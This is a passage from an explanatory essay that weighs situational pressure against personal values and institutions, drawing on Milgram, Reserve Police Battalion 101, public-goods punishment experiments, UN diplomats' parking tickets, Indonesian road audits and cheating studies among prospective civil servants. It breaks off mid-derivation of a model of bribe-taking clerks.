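Milgram's own explanation was that people under authority enter an *agentic state*, in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling fully responsible. When he asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, the obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. That difference is smaller than the theory implies, though they may have felt differently while pressing the switches.

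Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, proposed that people commit vicious acts because they identify with an authority who presents those acts as virtuous. On this account, called *engaged followership*, Milgram's participants kept giving shocks because they believed in the scientific project. If so, the experiments don't show situations overriding values, because the participants were acting on something they valued.

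Supporters of this account tested it with a task that hurt nobody. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by mere authority*, asked people to pick negative adjectives to describe increasingly pleasant groups. People were more likely to continue when a prompt appealed more to the goals of science, and less likely when it sounded more like an order. Milgram's participants also seemed pleased to have helped, since 44 percent of those who answered a later questionnaire were "very glad" to have taken part, according to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*. But Milgram had sent the questionnaire with a report explaining the deception, so they already knew that nobody had been hurt.

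In the interviews recorded straight after the sessions, fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment. Grzyb and Dolinski add that people in another study obeyed just as much when they thought the word task was a commercial marketing test. They point out that the fourth phrase, "You have no other choice", contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. People may have rebelled because that promise was broken rather than because they were given an order.

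Recordings of Milgram's sessions suggest that the most obedient people weren't especially devoted to the science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Kaposi and Sumeghy checked 136 sessions against the five steps a teacher was supposed to follow for every shock. People who went to the end broke the rules in 48.4 percent of their rounds, compared with 30.6 percent for those who eventually quit. Most often, they broke them by reading the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't have heard it.

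Timing may explain part of that gap. Both groups made few mistakes early on and more once the learner protested loudly, and the average for people who stayed to the end includes more of those later rounds. The mistakes may also have come from panic, which people who cared about the experiment could feel too. Still, someone who mainly wanted good data would presumably have waited for the screaming to stop before continuing.

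A simpler explanation is that people obeyed to avoid embarrassment. Milgram noticed that they dreaded seeming rude if they refused the experimenter face to face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which an average of 11 percent of participants continued to the end in versions where they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with 55 percent where they couldn't. Embarrassment would explain this difference well, but the versions also differed in other ways. In one version that required no confrontation, participants were free to choose mild shocks, so they had nothing to refuse.

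In their own experiment, which stopped at 150 volts, Grzyb and Dolinski had some participants teach the learner before testing him. Of the 40 who taught him, 31 reached 150 volts, compared with 36 of the 40 who only tested him. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experimenter had to give more prompts to the people who had taught the learner.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

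In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning asked why the members of a German police unit became mass murderers. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, most of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. The rank and file were mainly working-class, with a large minority from the lower middle class, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. They had grown up before the Nazis took power.

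On the morning of 13 July 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp ordered the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 to round up the village's Jews, set aside the men who were fit to work, and shoot the women, the children and the old. Trapp was visibly distressed, and he told the older men in the battalion that any of them who didn't feel up to the task could step out.

About a dozen men took Trapp's offer to be excused, and he protected them from an angry captain. The others shot about 1,500 people that day, most of them at close range. Once the killing began, more men dropped out by asking their sergeants for other work or by keeping out of sight. Browning estimated that between 10 and 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of shooting. He noted that in decades of post-war trials, defence lawyers had failed to document a single case in which a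 German suffered severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

Over the next sixteen months, the battalion took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and put about 45,000 more on trains to the death camp at Treblinka. Some of the men became eager killers who volunteered for shootings. The largest group killed when told to but didn't volunteer, and fewer than a fifth refused or evaded.

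Browning gave several reasons for this, including deference to authority, wartime brutality and years of racist propaganda, but he especially stressed conformity. The men had to decide within moments, in front of everyone, and a man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked looking like a coward. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to do it, which avoided suggesting that the others were doing wrong.

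Browning drew on Milgram to explain the shootings at Józefów, but the comparison is awkward because the victims were within reach and the commander allowed his men to refuse. In Milgram's experiments, people obeyed less when they were close to the learner and when the experimenter gave weak direction. If most of the policemen still took part in the killing, something missing from Milgram's laboratory must have pushed them. Ties to their comrades and hatred of Jews are two candidates.

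In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), which used many of the same interrogation records, Daniel Goldhagen argued that the men killed out of hatred. He held that they, like most Germans of their time, had long believed Jews to be so evil and dangerous that they had to be eliminated, and so thought they were doing right. They knew they could refuse, and few did. Many were crueller than their orders required, and some took photographs as mementoes.

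Browning replied that Germans had also murdered Poles, Soviet prisoners of war and disabled Germans, without centuries of hatred towards those groups to explain it. The battalion included a few men from Luxembourg, who hadn't grown up in Germany. They apparently behaved much like the rest, although there is little evidence about them.

The two historians also disagreed about which testimony to trust. Police and prosecutors had interrogated the men in the 1960s, when admitting to hatred of Jews could have hurt a man's legal position. Goldhagen therefore discounted any statement in which a man excused himself, unless other evidence supported it. Browning objected that this removed most of the evidence that could have counted against Goldhagen's theory.

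The high rate of killing fits either explanation, because everyone in the battalion faced the same order and had lived for years under the same propaganda. Neither explains why that particular dozen stepped out. To decide between the two, a historian would need to know what the same men would have done if Trapp had ordered them to shoot villagers they had nothing against, or what a battalion without their upbringing would have done at Józefów.

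The explanations also reinforce each other, since it presumably takes less pressure to make a man shoot people he despises than people he likes. As with the clerks, moral reluctance is weighed against net gain. Antisemitism would reduce the reluctance to kill Jews, and Trapp's order and the watching comrades would increase the net gain from doing so. *Shock Treatment*, a paper about restaging Milgram's experiments, cites recent studies of Nazi perpetrators who seem to have known exactly what they were doing and believed in it. Its evidence is mostly about functionaries such as Adolf Eichmann, though, who made a career of the deportations, so it isn't a good guide to the motives of middle-aged reservists from Hamburg.

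### Rescuers who were asked

Situations can bring out courage as well as cruelty. In *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000), Federico Varese and Meir Yaish compared people who rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe with people who didn't. Being asked for help strongly predicted giving it, so some of the people who didn't help might have done so if someone had asked them.

But people in hiding chose carefully whom to ask, because the wrong neighbour might turn them in. Suppose that in a village of 1,000 people, 100 would hide someone if asked, and 5 of those would offer without being asked. If fugitives approach 50 people they have good reason to trust and 40 say yes, then 80 percent of those asked will help, compared with at most 5 of the other 950. The request still matters a great deal, because most of the 40 would have done nothing without it. But it wouldn't have worked on the 900 villagers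 who would have said no, so comparing people who were asked with people who weren't makes villagers in general look more persuadable than they are.

### Hurried students and coached guards

A much smaller pressure can also change whether people help. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 45 percent of those who thought they were due right away and 10 percent of those who thought they were late. Students on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan weren't significantly more likely to help than the others, but a study of 40 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

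Psychology textbooks have often presented the Stanford prison experiment of 1971 as even more dramatic evidence. Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and some of the guards became cruel. He concluded that this was a "natural consequence" of wearing a guard's uniform. But *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) draws on archival research showing that the organisers coached the guards to create fear and boredom among the prisoners, down to details such as blindfolds and strip searches. In the later BBC Prison Study, where nobody coached the guards, coercion didn't take hold.

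The Stanford experiment therefore can't show that a role alone makes people cruel. At most it is another case of people following an authority's lead, and it lacked the many variations Milgram used to test which part of the situation mattered.

Solomon Asch's earlier work is better evidence about the effect of group pressure alone. He asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors all gave the same obviously wrong answer. Lönnqvist reports that about 75 percent of participants went along with the group at least once. But participants gave independent answers about 68 percent of the time, and some never conformed.

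### Do people have stable characters?

Some philosophers have concluded from such experiments that people don't have character traits of the kind we usually credit them with. We expect a compassionate person to help people in need in many different situations, but most of Darley and Batson's hurried students walked past a groaning man because they were a few minutes late. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense, and that we mistakenly explain people's behaviour by their traits rather than their situations.

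John Doris, who later defended Milgram's findings with Niemi and Machery, made a more moderate case in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepted that people have stable traits, but thought most of them are narrow. Someone might reliably be brave in a storm at sea with friends but not at all brave in other kinds of danger. On this view, it is a mistake to infer that a colleague who is honest about expenses would be honest with his wife.

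One reply is that the students may have been compassionate but torn, because the experimenter was relying on them to arrive on time. Darley and Batson themselves suggested that conflict, rather than callousness, explained why some didn't stop. Defenders of the ancient idea of virtue add that Aristotle never thought it was common. An experiment in which most people fail counts against the claim that nearly everybody has a robustly good character, but not against a theory in which virtue is rare.

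Personality psychologists can answer, as they did to Mischel, that traits show up in averages over many occasions, whereas these experiments mostly tested each person once. This is a good reply to Harman if he meant that people don't differ in lasting ways. It is a weaker reply to Doris, because a person can have a high average on a trait and still behave badly in particular kinds of situations.

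People's average behavior in ordinary life is also a poor guide to how they will behave under much greater pressure. In the earlier example, a clerk with a moral cost of 115 is more scrupulous than about 69 percent of his colleagues, and his record will probably show it as long as the temptations are ordinary. If the net gain from a bribe rises to 160, he will take it, as will nearly all his colleagues, and his employer could not have predicted this from his good record.

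## How far do rules and penalties move behaviour?

Even if an employer can't predict from clerks' records how they would handle a bigger bribe, the employer can still change the rules, for example by auditing more permits. To see how much that would help, researchers need to observe the same people under two sets of rules. Economists can arrange this in a laboratory, and occasionally a government makes it possible by introducing a penalty.

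### Letting people punish free riders

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) used the same common-pot game as Fischbacher and colleagues, in which each of the four players gets 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. In Zurich, 112 students played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten rounds in which they could give each other punishment points after seeing one another's contributions. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. Giving someone one point cost the punisher 1 token, and giving the maximum of ten cost 30.

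Suppose a free rider has earned 44 tokens in a group where the other three contributed everything and earned 24 each. If each of the three then spends one token on a punishment point, the free rider loses 30 percent and ends up with 30.8, slightly less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing everything. The punishers are left with 23 each. In the last round, spending that token earns them nothing, so people who cared only about money would keep it. If everyone cared only about money and knew that the others did too, nobody would fear punishment, and allowing it would not change their behaviour.

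Contributions were much higher when punishment was allowed. Among groups that stayed together, contributions in the last round averaged 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. Among groups that the computer reshuffled every round, they averaged 1.9 and 12.3. Some students played with punishment first and others played with it second. In either order, contributions jumped as soon as punishment was introduced or fell as soon as it was removed.

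In the groups that stayed together, 53 percent of the 40 students gave nothing in the last round without punishment, and 82.5 percent of the same students gave everything in the last round with it. At least 14 of them must therefore have given nothing without punishment and everything with it. An observer who saw only one set of rounds would have badly misjudged those 14.

The rule worked only because some students were willing to pay to punish. In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) cite a theoretical result by Fehr and Schmidt that a selfish minority can stop a fair-minded majority from cooperating in the ordinary game, but even a fair-minded minority can get everyone to cooperate when players can punish. So the same mixture of people can produce either result, though a group with no fair-minded people would presumably gain nothing from the power to punish.

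Punishment also lowered earnings at first. The groups that stayed together earned less with it than without it until the fourth round, and the reshuffled groups earned more with it only in the last two rounds. By then players rarely needed to punish each other. In the groups that stayed together, players who were punished for giving less than the full 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

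### The same rule in sixteen cities

Students in Zurich may have used this power unusually well. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The groups stayed together for ten rounds under each rule, and a punishment point now cost the punisher one token and the target three. The table shows average contributions over the ten rounds in eight of the cities.

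| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Averaged over all 16 cities, the power to punish raised contributions from 8.6 to 12.9 tokens. But it made no significant difference in five cities, and it widened the gap between the most and least cooperative cities from 6.6 tokens to 12.3. Students in Muscat gave twice as much as students in Melbourne without punishment, but considerably less with it. Which city is more cooperative therefore depends on the rule, just as the ranking of Lewontin's genotypes depended on the temperature.

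Students in every city punished free riders, with only slight differences in severity. The cities differed much more in *antisocial punishment*, which means punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities players punished generous members of their group as harshly as free riders. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its students contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90).

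Suppose, for example, that one player gives 20 tokens and the other three give 5 each. Each player gets 14 tokens back from the pot, so the generous player has 14 and the others have 29 each. If one of the others then spends 3 tokens to punish the generous player, that player is left with 5. Few people would give 20 tokens again after that, and a free rider who saw it happen would have no reason to start giving more.

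Revenge seems to be part of the explanation. Players never found out who had punished them, but someone who had given little could guess it was a more generous member. In most of the cities, people who were punished in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players resented do-gooders who made them look bad, or enjoyed coming out ahead.

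They then compared the results from each city with national survey data. Antisocial punishment was weaker in countries whose citizens more strongly condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging bus fares, and in countries with more trustworthy courts and police. These attitudes to cheating are examples of *norms*, shared views about what people ought to do, which others back up with approval or disapproval. The economist Herbert Gintis also noticed a link with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China doesn't fit, because students in Chengdu punished cooperators rather little.

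The experiment covered only 15 countries, with one or two groups of students in each, so it's hard to tell which of these national differences matters, or whether something else explains them all. But it does show that the same rule can have very different effects on comparable people in different places. The rule let students punish each other, so its effect depended on whom they wanted to punish. A government that does the punishing itself avoids that problem.

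### Diplomats who didn't have to pay

Diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking tickets until late 2002. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines totalling over $18 million. The most common violation was stopping in a no-standing or loading zone, typically across someone else's driveway or a shop entrance.

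*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) treats diplomats' parking in New York as a natural experiment. Officials from 149 countries worked in the same place, most of them within a mile of the UN building, and none faced any legal penalty for parking illegally. If penalties were all that restrained people, nearly all of these diplomats would have parked wherever they liked.

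The penalty changed in autumn 2002, when the State Department let the city take the diplomatic number plates off any vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets. The city made an example of 30 countries. The average country had 978 unpaid violations in the five years before the change and 11 in the three years after it. The yearly average fell by 98 percent, from about 196 to fewer than 4.

The next table gives unpaid violations per diplomat per year for some of the countries. The corruption score comes from 1998 surveys of experts and investors. It runs from −2.6 for the least corrupt of these countries to 1.6 for the most corrupt.

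| Country | Corruption score | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 0.50 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Russia | 0.69 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Before the penalty, diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to leave more tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel estimate that going from a country as corrupt as Nigeria to one as clean as Norway would cut violations by about 80 percent. So without a penalty, the norms diplomats brought with them made a large difference to how they parked.

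The penalty reduced violations more than a change in norms would have. Switching from Nigerian to Norwegian norms would have cut violations by 80%, while the threat of losing number plates cut them by about 98%.

The penalty didn't remove the connection with corruption, however. In proportional terms, the estimated link was about as strong after 2002 as before. Suppose that one mission would have had 100 violations a year without the penalty, and an equally large one from a much cleaner country would have had 20. A 98 percent cut leaves them with 2 and 0.4. The first mission still commits five times as many violations as the second, but the gap between them has shrunk from 80 to 1.6. For someone who keeps getting blocked in, the penalty has practically abolished the difference between the countries. For someone deciding which mission to trust when nobody is enforcing the rules, the difference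 may be as large as ever. (The estimate is also imprecise, since there were so few violations left to compare, and the proportional link could have become a good deal weaker or stronger.)

### Did the diplomats' own values make the difference?

Corruption at home was a poor predictor of how many violations a particular country's diplomats committed. Before the penalty, the raw correlation between corruption and violations per diplomat was only 0.18, which corresponds to about 3 percent of the variance. Kuwait had the worst record although experts rated it fairly clean, and Colombia, which they rated fairly corrupt, had no unpaid violations. The stronger result comes from a statistical model that allows for the size of each mission and is less affected by a few extreme countries.

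Individuals also differed widely. Before the penalty, a diplomat left an average of 0.9 tickets a month unpaid, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so a lot of the tickets must have come from a fairly small number of months in which a diplomat left far more than the average unpaid.

Wealth doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Richer governments could buy their diplomats more parking spaces, but the link between corruption and illegal parking didn't weaken when Fisman and Miguel controlled for national income. The link also held for violations committed between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. more than five blocks from the UN, so the illegal parking wasn't just a side effect of busy working days.

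A more serious possibility is that diplomats from clean countries feared punishment by their own governments, an incentive that wouldn't appear in New York's records. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of this but found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in 504 European news outlets over the whole period, and diplomats with many early violations didn't leave New York any sooner. A former city official who had dealt with the missions said that they rarely, if ever, punished anyone for parking tickets. None of this is conclusive, and Fisman and Miguel accept that if such fears were important, the tickets would be a better measure of a country's tolerance of corruption than of a diplomat's personal values.

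The fall in 2002 is easier to interpret. Violations had already dropped after the attacks of September 2001, but they dropped much more steeply when the new penalty came in. Many diplomats came and went during the eight years of the study, but they couldn't all have been replaced in the few weeks it took violations to collapse. Violations fell by more than 90 percent even when paid tickets are included, so the diplomats were parking better, not just paying their tickets.

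Before the penalty, diplomats also collected more tickets the longer they stayed in the city. The proportional increase was greatest among those from clean countries, though they started from a very low level. They may have found out only gradually that nothing would happen to them. Fisman and Miguel think that living without enforcement partly eroded the standards they had brought from home. (The slower effects of institutions on values are the subject of the next section.)

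### Audits of village roads

New York's penalty was unusually easy to enforce, because an illegally parked car has its number plate in plain view. Most corruption is better hidden. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested how much audits could reduce corruption in 608 Indonesian villages about to build gravel roads with government grants. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of an audit. Before building started, Olken told a random selection of the villages that government auditors would certainly come.

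To measure corruption, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors checked prices with local suppliers and asked villagers what wages they had received. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent, and counted the difference as missing. Since some material always gets lost in construction, his team also built test roads without corruption and adjusted the measure for normal losses.

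Knowing that an audit was certain reduced missing spending in Indonesian villages by almost a third, from 27.7 percent to 19.2 percent, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. This is good evidence that audits work, because the villages to be audited were chosen at random. But almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where everyone knew the auditors were coming.

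Olken's explanation is that the auditors seldom caught anyone in the act and mostly found procedural faults, such as irregular paperwork. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The main threat was embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. Audits had the most effect where officials soon faced an election, which suggests they cared what voters heard.

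How much audits deter the clerks depends on the penalty. Suppose that half of them take a bribe when the chance of an audit is 4 percent and the net gain is 100. Two offices then start auditing every clerk. In the first, a guilty clerk suffers only embarrassment equivalent to losing 15, so the net gain falls to 85.6 and about 32 percent still take the bribe. In the second, the penalty is equivalent to losing 60, so the net gain falls to 42.4 and fewer than 3 percent take it.

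Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their own relatives. Auditors can detect missing gravel by comparing receipts with the road, but receipts don't show whether a worker is related to an official. Olken takes the extra hiring of relatives as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another. If so, some officials were as willing as before to profit from the road, and the 8.5-point fall in missing spending overstates how much less they gained from it. In New York, by contrast, a diplomat who stopped parking illegally had no obvious substitute.

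Olken also tried asking villagers to keep watch. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials had to account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but on average the fall in missing spending was small and not statistically significant. The invitations reduced the amount missing from wages but not from materials. Villagers who had worked on the road wanted their pay, but each stood to gain only a little from stopping the theft of gravel and, like the students in Zurich, was tempted to leave the effort to others.

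### When a fine makes people behave worse

A penalty can also increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studies day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. According to a 1998 draft of the study, the researchers counted late parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine for twelve weeks. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels, a few dollars. The number of late parents rose significantly and didn't fall after the fine ended.

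The usual interpretation is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Parents who had felt bad about keeping her waiting now felt that they were paying for it. *Is a Fine Still a Price*, a later attempt to replicate the result, describes this interpretation as intuitively powerful.

Suppose that arriving late is worth 30 shekels to a mother, but her moral cost is 40, because she would give up that much to avoid feeling guilty about the teacher. She comes on time. If a 10-shekel fine reduces her moral cost to 15, the fine and the moral cost add up to only 25, so she comes late. When the centre drops the fine, her moral cost stays at 15, so she keeps coming late. The model of the clerks can't produce this result, because it assumes that a penalty reduces the net gain without changing the moral cost.

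Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone's conscience to change. A day-care centre and its parents never spell out everything that might happen if a parent is late, and parents can learn something about this from a penalty. A father who had worried that the centre might refuse to take his child any more could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst he had to fear. He would then have less reason to be on time than he had imagined. This would also explain why lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, since he wouldn't forget what he had learned. We can't tell from the number of late parents alone which explanation is right.

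Either way, the result concerns a small fine. A fine of 50 shekels would have kept the mother in the example on time even if it had removed all her guilt. Once New York began to enforce its parking fines, few diplomats treated them as a price by paying for each ticket and parking illegally as before. Most of their tickets cost 55 dollars, and the worst offenders probably felt little guilt for a fine to remove, since they had been blocking driveways for years without paying.

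## Do institutions shape people's values and choose who holds office?

Changing the office's rules may also change the clerks' consciences, and asking which matters more assumes that we can change one without the other. One reason to think the rules have this effect is that the diplomats in New York collected more parking tickets the longer they lived without enforcement.

Values and institutions can affect each other in at least three ways. Years in an office where everybody takes bribes may make a clerk less troubled by bribery. An audit department works only if its auditors mind cheating enough to report it. And an office where bribes are easy to get may attract applicants who want to take them. If these effects are large, some of what looks like an effect of values is really a delayed effect of institutions, or the other way round.

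### Two Germanys

The ideal test of whether institutions shape values would put similar people under different governments for a few decades. Germany came close to this between 1945 and 1990, because the victorious powers set the border between East and West without asking which Germans wanted communism.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. Some of this could have been self-interest, because poorer people gain more from a generous state. But their 2005 working paper reports that a difference remained after they controlled for economic incentives. It was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. That is what we would expect if the regime had changed people's views.

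The comparison assumes that without the division, people in the two halves would have held similar views. If the eastern regions already leaned towards a strong state before the war, or if the people who liked communism least moved west before the Berlin Wall went up, the regime caused less of the gap than the comparison suggests. The comparison also can't show how the regime changed people. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes two possible explanations: schools taught the virtues of communism, or people got used to an intrusive public sector.

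Opinions about the state aren't quite the same as values. A woman in Leipzig whose factory closed after reunification may want more state intervention than her cousin in Munich because she thinks markets work badly, even though they care about the same things. So the German evidence is good evidence that institutions shape political opinions, but weaker evidence that they shape values.

The effect wore off slowly. In 2005, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the two groups' views would take one to two generations to converge completely. That now looks optimistic, because *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still favored redistribution more strongly than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed significantly. There were signs of the difference even among people born after reunification, who presumably got it from their parents.

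### Dark traits in corrupt societies

Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality across countries*, studied a trait closer to conscience called D, the proposed common factor behind psychopathy, narcissism and the other dark traits. Their data covered more than 1.7 million people in 183 countries and over 140,000 in the 50 American states, according to Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*.

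Researchers compared places' average scores for “dark” personality (D) with their levels of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about twenty years earlier. Places with worse conditions had higher scores. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* lists Indonesia, Mexico, Louisiana and Nevada among the high scorers and Denmark, New Zealand, Utah and Vermont among the low scorers. It describes the link as moderate.

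The study measured the conditions first, so respondents' callousness now can't have caused their countries' corruption twenty years ago, but their parents' callousness could have. If a country had many callous people in 1980, they could have made it corrupt by 2000 and raised callous children by 2020, and the figures would look the same. The occupying powers imposed two systems on Germany, but no outsider imposed corruption on Mexico or honesty on New Zealand, so we can't tell from the study whether corruption made people callous or callous people made their countries corrupt.

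The D scores could also mislead. People chose to take the test online, and those who did so in Indonesia may be unrepresentative of their country in different ways from those who did so in Denmark. Most people score low on D, so anyone who ticks the middle of the scale out of habit or boredom gets a higher score than average. If people do this more often in some countries, those countries' average scores will be inflated.

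Ingo Zettler argues that even small variations in D can strongly affect how societies function, because dark traits are linked to aggression, cheating and exploitation. That is plausible, since a small shift in an average can greatly change the number of people at the extreme. But this study measured the variations, not their consequences.

### Who wants a government job?

Even if institutions never changed anyone's values, they could still affect who runs them. Economists have studied this by giving students a chance to cheat and asking what jobs they want.

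In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang had 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, each roll a die 42 times in private, and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. One roll can't show who lied, but the total of 42 rolls gives a fair idea. About 34 percent of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach no more than about one time in a hundred.

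Students with above-median totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. That result is statistically weak, but Hanna and Wang found a stronger one when they used each student's exact total instead of splitting the students at the median. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to prefer a government job.

To test whether cheating at dice is related to corruption, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the prize. For an earlier study, Hanna and Iqbal Dhaliwal had arranged surprise visits to the nurses' clinics over more than two years. Nurses with above-median dice totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent while collecting their pay. Their totals didn't predict whether the doctors at the same clinics turned up, so badly run clinics probably aren't the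 whole explanation.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark, which usually ranks as one of the least corrupt countries in the world. They tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Each student thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die land on the screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. A correct guess paid 2 kroner, about 33 US cents. After 40 rounds, the researchers estimated each student's cheat rate as

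(6/5) × (correct guesses/40 − 1/6).

An honest guesser is right one time in six, so their cheat rate should be about 0. Someone who claims to have guessed right every time has a cheat rate of 1, and someone who claims 15 correct guesses has a rate of 0.25.

Students who ranked public administration among their top two job choices cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This gap is only about a quarter of a standard deviation because individuals differed so much. Barfort and colleagues estimate that 14 to 17 percent of the students hardly cheated and 17 to 23 percent cheated almost every time.

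Pay alone might explain why government jobs attract dishonest students in India but honest ones in Denmark. In many poor countries the government pays better than private firms, whereas these Danish students could expect to start on about 5,000 kroner a month less in the public sector. When Barfort and colleagues asked them to choose between imaginary jobs at different salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students. Once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner a month more than the private one, the students who chose it were less honest than those who didn't. The experiment didn't vary corruption or monitoring, so it couldn't test whether corruption or weak monitoring also attracts cheats.

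A study in Russia is another reason for caution. In *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (2021), Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues ran similar games at two universities. Students who wanted public jobs were less willing to cheat or bribe than those who wanted private ones, even though corruption is widespread in Russia. One possible explanation is that honest people enter the civil service and then become less honest. There is slight evidence of something similar among the Indian nurses, as those who had worked for the government longer reported higher dice scores. But that would also happen if the more honest nurses tended to leave.

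The Danish students weren't notably honest either, with an average cheat rate of 42 percent. The Indian students' totals averaged 168 points. Honest reports would have averaged 147 and the maximum was 252, so they took about 20 percent of what they could have gained by lying. The games are too different for us to rank the two countries, and pretending to have thought of another number may feel less like lying than misreporting a die. Still, these figures don't suggest that Danish government is clean because Danes never cheat. If every official came from the group that wanted public administration, the average cheat rate in the civil service would be 36 percent instead of 42. Monitoring and habits learned at work probably explain more of the difference between Danish and Indian government than this self-selection does.

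### When values and institutions support each other

Kazeev and Phan think it is confusing to ask whether broken values cause broken countries or broken countries cause broken values. They argue that values and institutions form a *joint equilibrium*, in which each helps to keep the other in place. Suppose that in some town people get jobs only through relatives. A father who refuses on principle to ring his cousin just leaves his son unemployed, so making the call comes to seem like a father's duty. And when most people think of it as a duty, nobody reports the officials who hand out the jobs. (Kazeev and Phan use the argument to oppose training AI systems on whatever most people prefer.)

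They support it with surveys about bribery and *wasta*, an Arabic word for personal connections. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through wasta was common. Fewer than half of those in Iraq and Lebanon said an official was never justified in taking a bribe. In another survey, 54 percent of people in Lebanon and 25 percent in Jordan had used connections to get public services. Europeans aren't so different, since 68 percent agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, and 53 percent agreed that political connections are the only way to succeed in business.

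Most of these answers are about what people have seen or done, not what they value. A man who used his cousin to get his mother a hospital bed may hate that he had to. The question about whether bribes are justifiable does concern values, but some respondents may have been thinking of a policeman who can't feed his family on his salary. Kazeev and Phan call these preferences rational adaptations to bad institutions. If they were only that, people would stop using connections soon after the connections stopped being useful, and their values would add nothing to the explanation.

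Kazeev and Phan's answer draws on what the economists Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz call *equilibrium fictions*. If everybody believes the system is rigged, nobody starts the kind of firm that depends on trusting strangers. Anyone who tries fails, which convinces the others that they were right. New rules then change little, because people still expect the old behaviour. This seems to explain well why reforms fail, but it is mostly about beliefs rather than values. A would-be entrepreneur may value honest dealing as much as anybody but expect others to cheat her.

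The model of the clerks shows how conscience could have the same effect. Suppose now that a clerk feels less guilty about taking bribes when colleagues take them too. The clerks' moral costs average 160 if nobody in the office takes bribes and fall steadily to 40 if everybody does, still with a standard deviation of 30. The net gain from a bribe is 100. If a share *s* of the clerks took bribes last month, the share who take them this month is

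Φ((100 − 160 + 120*s*)/30) = Φ(4*s* − 2).

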